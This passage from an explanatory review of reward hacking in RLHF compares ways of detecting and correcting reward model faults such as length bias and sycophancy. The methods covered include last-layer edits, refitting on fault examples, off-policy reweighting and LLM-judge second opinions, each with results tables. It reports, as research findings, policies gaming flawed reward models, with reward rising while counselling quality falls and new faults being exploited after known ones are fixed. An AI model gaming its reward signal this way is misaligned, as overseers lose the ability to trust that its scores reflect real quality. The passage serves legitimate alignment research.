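People chose the longer answer in a third of the comparisons, so a reward model that never preferred the longer answer would penalize many answers that people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples that counter each bias lowered the average score on a general test of reward models by only about 0.9%. Even a reward model that favours longer answers as often as people do might favour them in the wrong cases.

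A developer can also check a suspected fault against human preferences before acting on it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected fault only if the reward model disagreed with a human preference on the pair where the fault appeared, and if changing the suspected feature in both directions confirms that it affects the score. Dynalize has no comparable check against people. But *RewardExplainer* starts from only 50 pairs per reward model, which will miss rare faults, and a feature that leads to one mistake may be a sign of quality elsewhere.

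Another safeguard is to cap the total loss of accuracy. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the last layer of a reward model so that it depended less on listed features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature, they chose the edit strength that changed the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a fixed limit. They then trained two language models with the original and edited rewards, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the results for quality from 1 to 10.

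| Language model and reward | Quality | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The edits reduced both faults, and quality rose for one language model and stayed the same for the other. This is encouraging, but the budget limits only the average loss of accuracy, so if answers that need to be long are rare in the held-out data, an edit could misjudge most of them and stay within the budget. A policy can also exploit any feature that Liu and colleagues didn't list.

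### Refitting the reward model

Instead of subtracting points, a developer could train the reward model on examples of the faults. Baldo and colleagues tried this with the faults Dynalize found in the counselling replies. They made about 15,000 new comparisons, each between a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty and a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these comparisons and the roughly 30,000 original training examples.

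The corrected reward model's accuracy on the test set hardly changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. When a policy was trained on it without penalties, the reward again kept rising while the counselling score rose and then fell. Most of the faults were new this time. Correcting a list of known faults evidently left enough others for the policy to exploit.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model without any new labels. They take the original comparisons and give more weight to those whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. For a comparison between answers A and B, the weight is

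[π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. This matters because a reward model too simple to fit human preferences everywhere has to make compromises, and the weights move its best fit towards the current outputs. They prove that with enough data, the refitted model approaches the best fit available for those outputs, whereas ordinary training generally doesn't. The policy then trains on the refitted reward, with the KL penalty measured from the current policy instead of the original one. No answer loses points for being uncertain, and the policy can move further from its start.

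On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three rounds of this method, as judged by a gold model. A separate test, with one run of each variant, shows where the improvement came from:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the KL penalty's reference point moved | 67.5% |
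| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point alone gave most of the gain, which means that a penalty on distance from the original policy had been holding back real improvement, as measured by the gold model. Refitting the reward model seems to have added between one and four points, but with one run each, differences that small could be chance.

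The refitting also used less extreme weights than the formula gives. Extreme weights make the estimate unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001. As a result, a comparison whose answers had become a million times more likely counted less than 2% more than before. The theorem about the best fit applies to the full weights, so it does little to explain why the method worked in practice.

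The weights contain information about where the policy is now, but not about what people think of its new answers. If the annotators' old comparisons never included a particular trick or a new kind of good answer, no weighting of those comparisons can teach the reward model about it. Ackermann and colleagues' win rates also don't show how many good answers the refitted model underrated.

### Getting a second opinion on uncertain answers

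A developer who doubts a score can get a better one from a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast preference model that compares pairs of answers and estimates how far each pair is from its training data. Pairs beyond a chosen limit go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving its verdict. That verdict can raise the reward for a good unfamiliar answer or lower the reward for a hack, whereas a penalty for uncertainty can only lower rewards.

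They tested this on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which style often misleads reward models, and compared it with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimate therefore helped find pairs that needed a second opinion. Gleave and Irving's ensemble had not helped in this way, perhaps because its members were too alike. Xu, Lu and colleagues instead measured distance from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues had recommended such measures because they can reveal an unfamiliar answer even when every reward model agrees about it.

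The gains in policy training were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when about 18% of pairs were sent to the judge at random, and 29.8% when a similar share was sent because they were the most uncertain. The preference model's errors on familiar-looking pairs never reach the judge, so a policy can still exploit them, along with any errors the judge makes. The benchmark accuracy reflects both good answers ranked too low and bad ones ranked too high, without separating them.

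Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain answers to human annotators as a next step. Doing this throughout training would be slow. The policy that reached 29.8% needed 21,363 verdicts from the judge, which would take one person about 350 hours at a minute each. It would take far less work to have people check a random sample and estimate what share of the uncertain answers are good. With 400 answers, the estimate would usually be within five percentage points of the true share.
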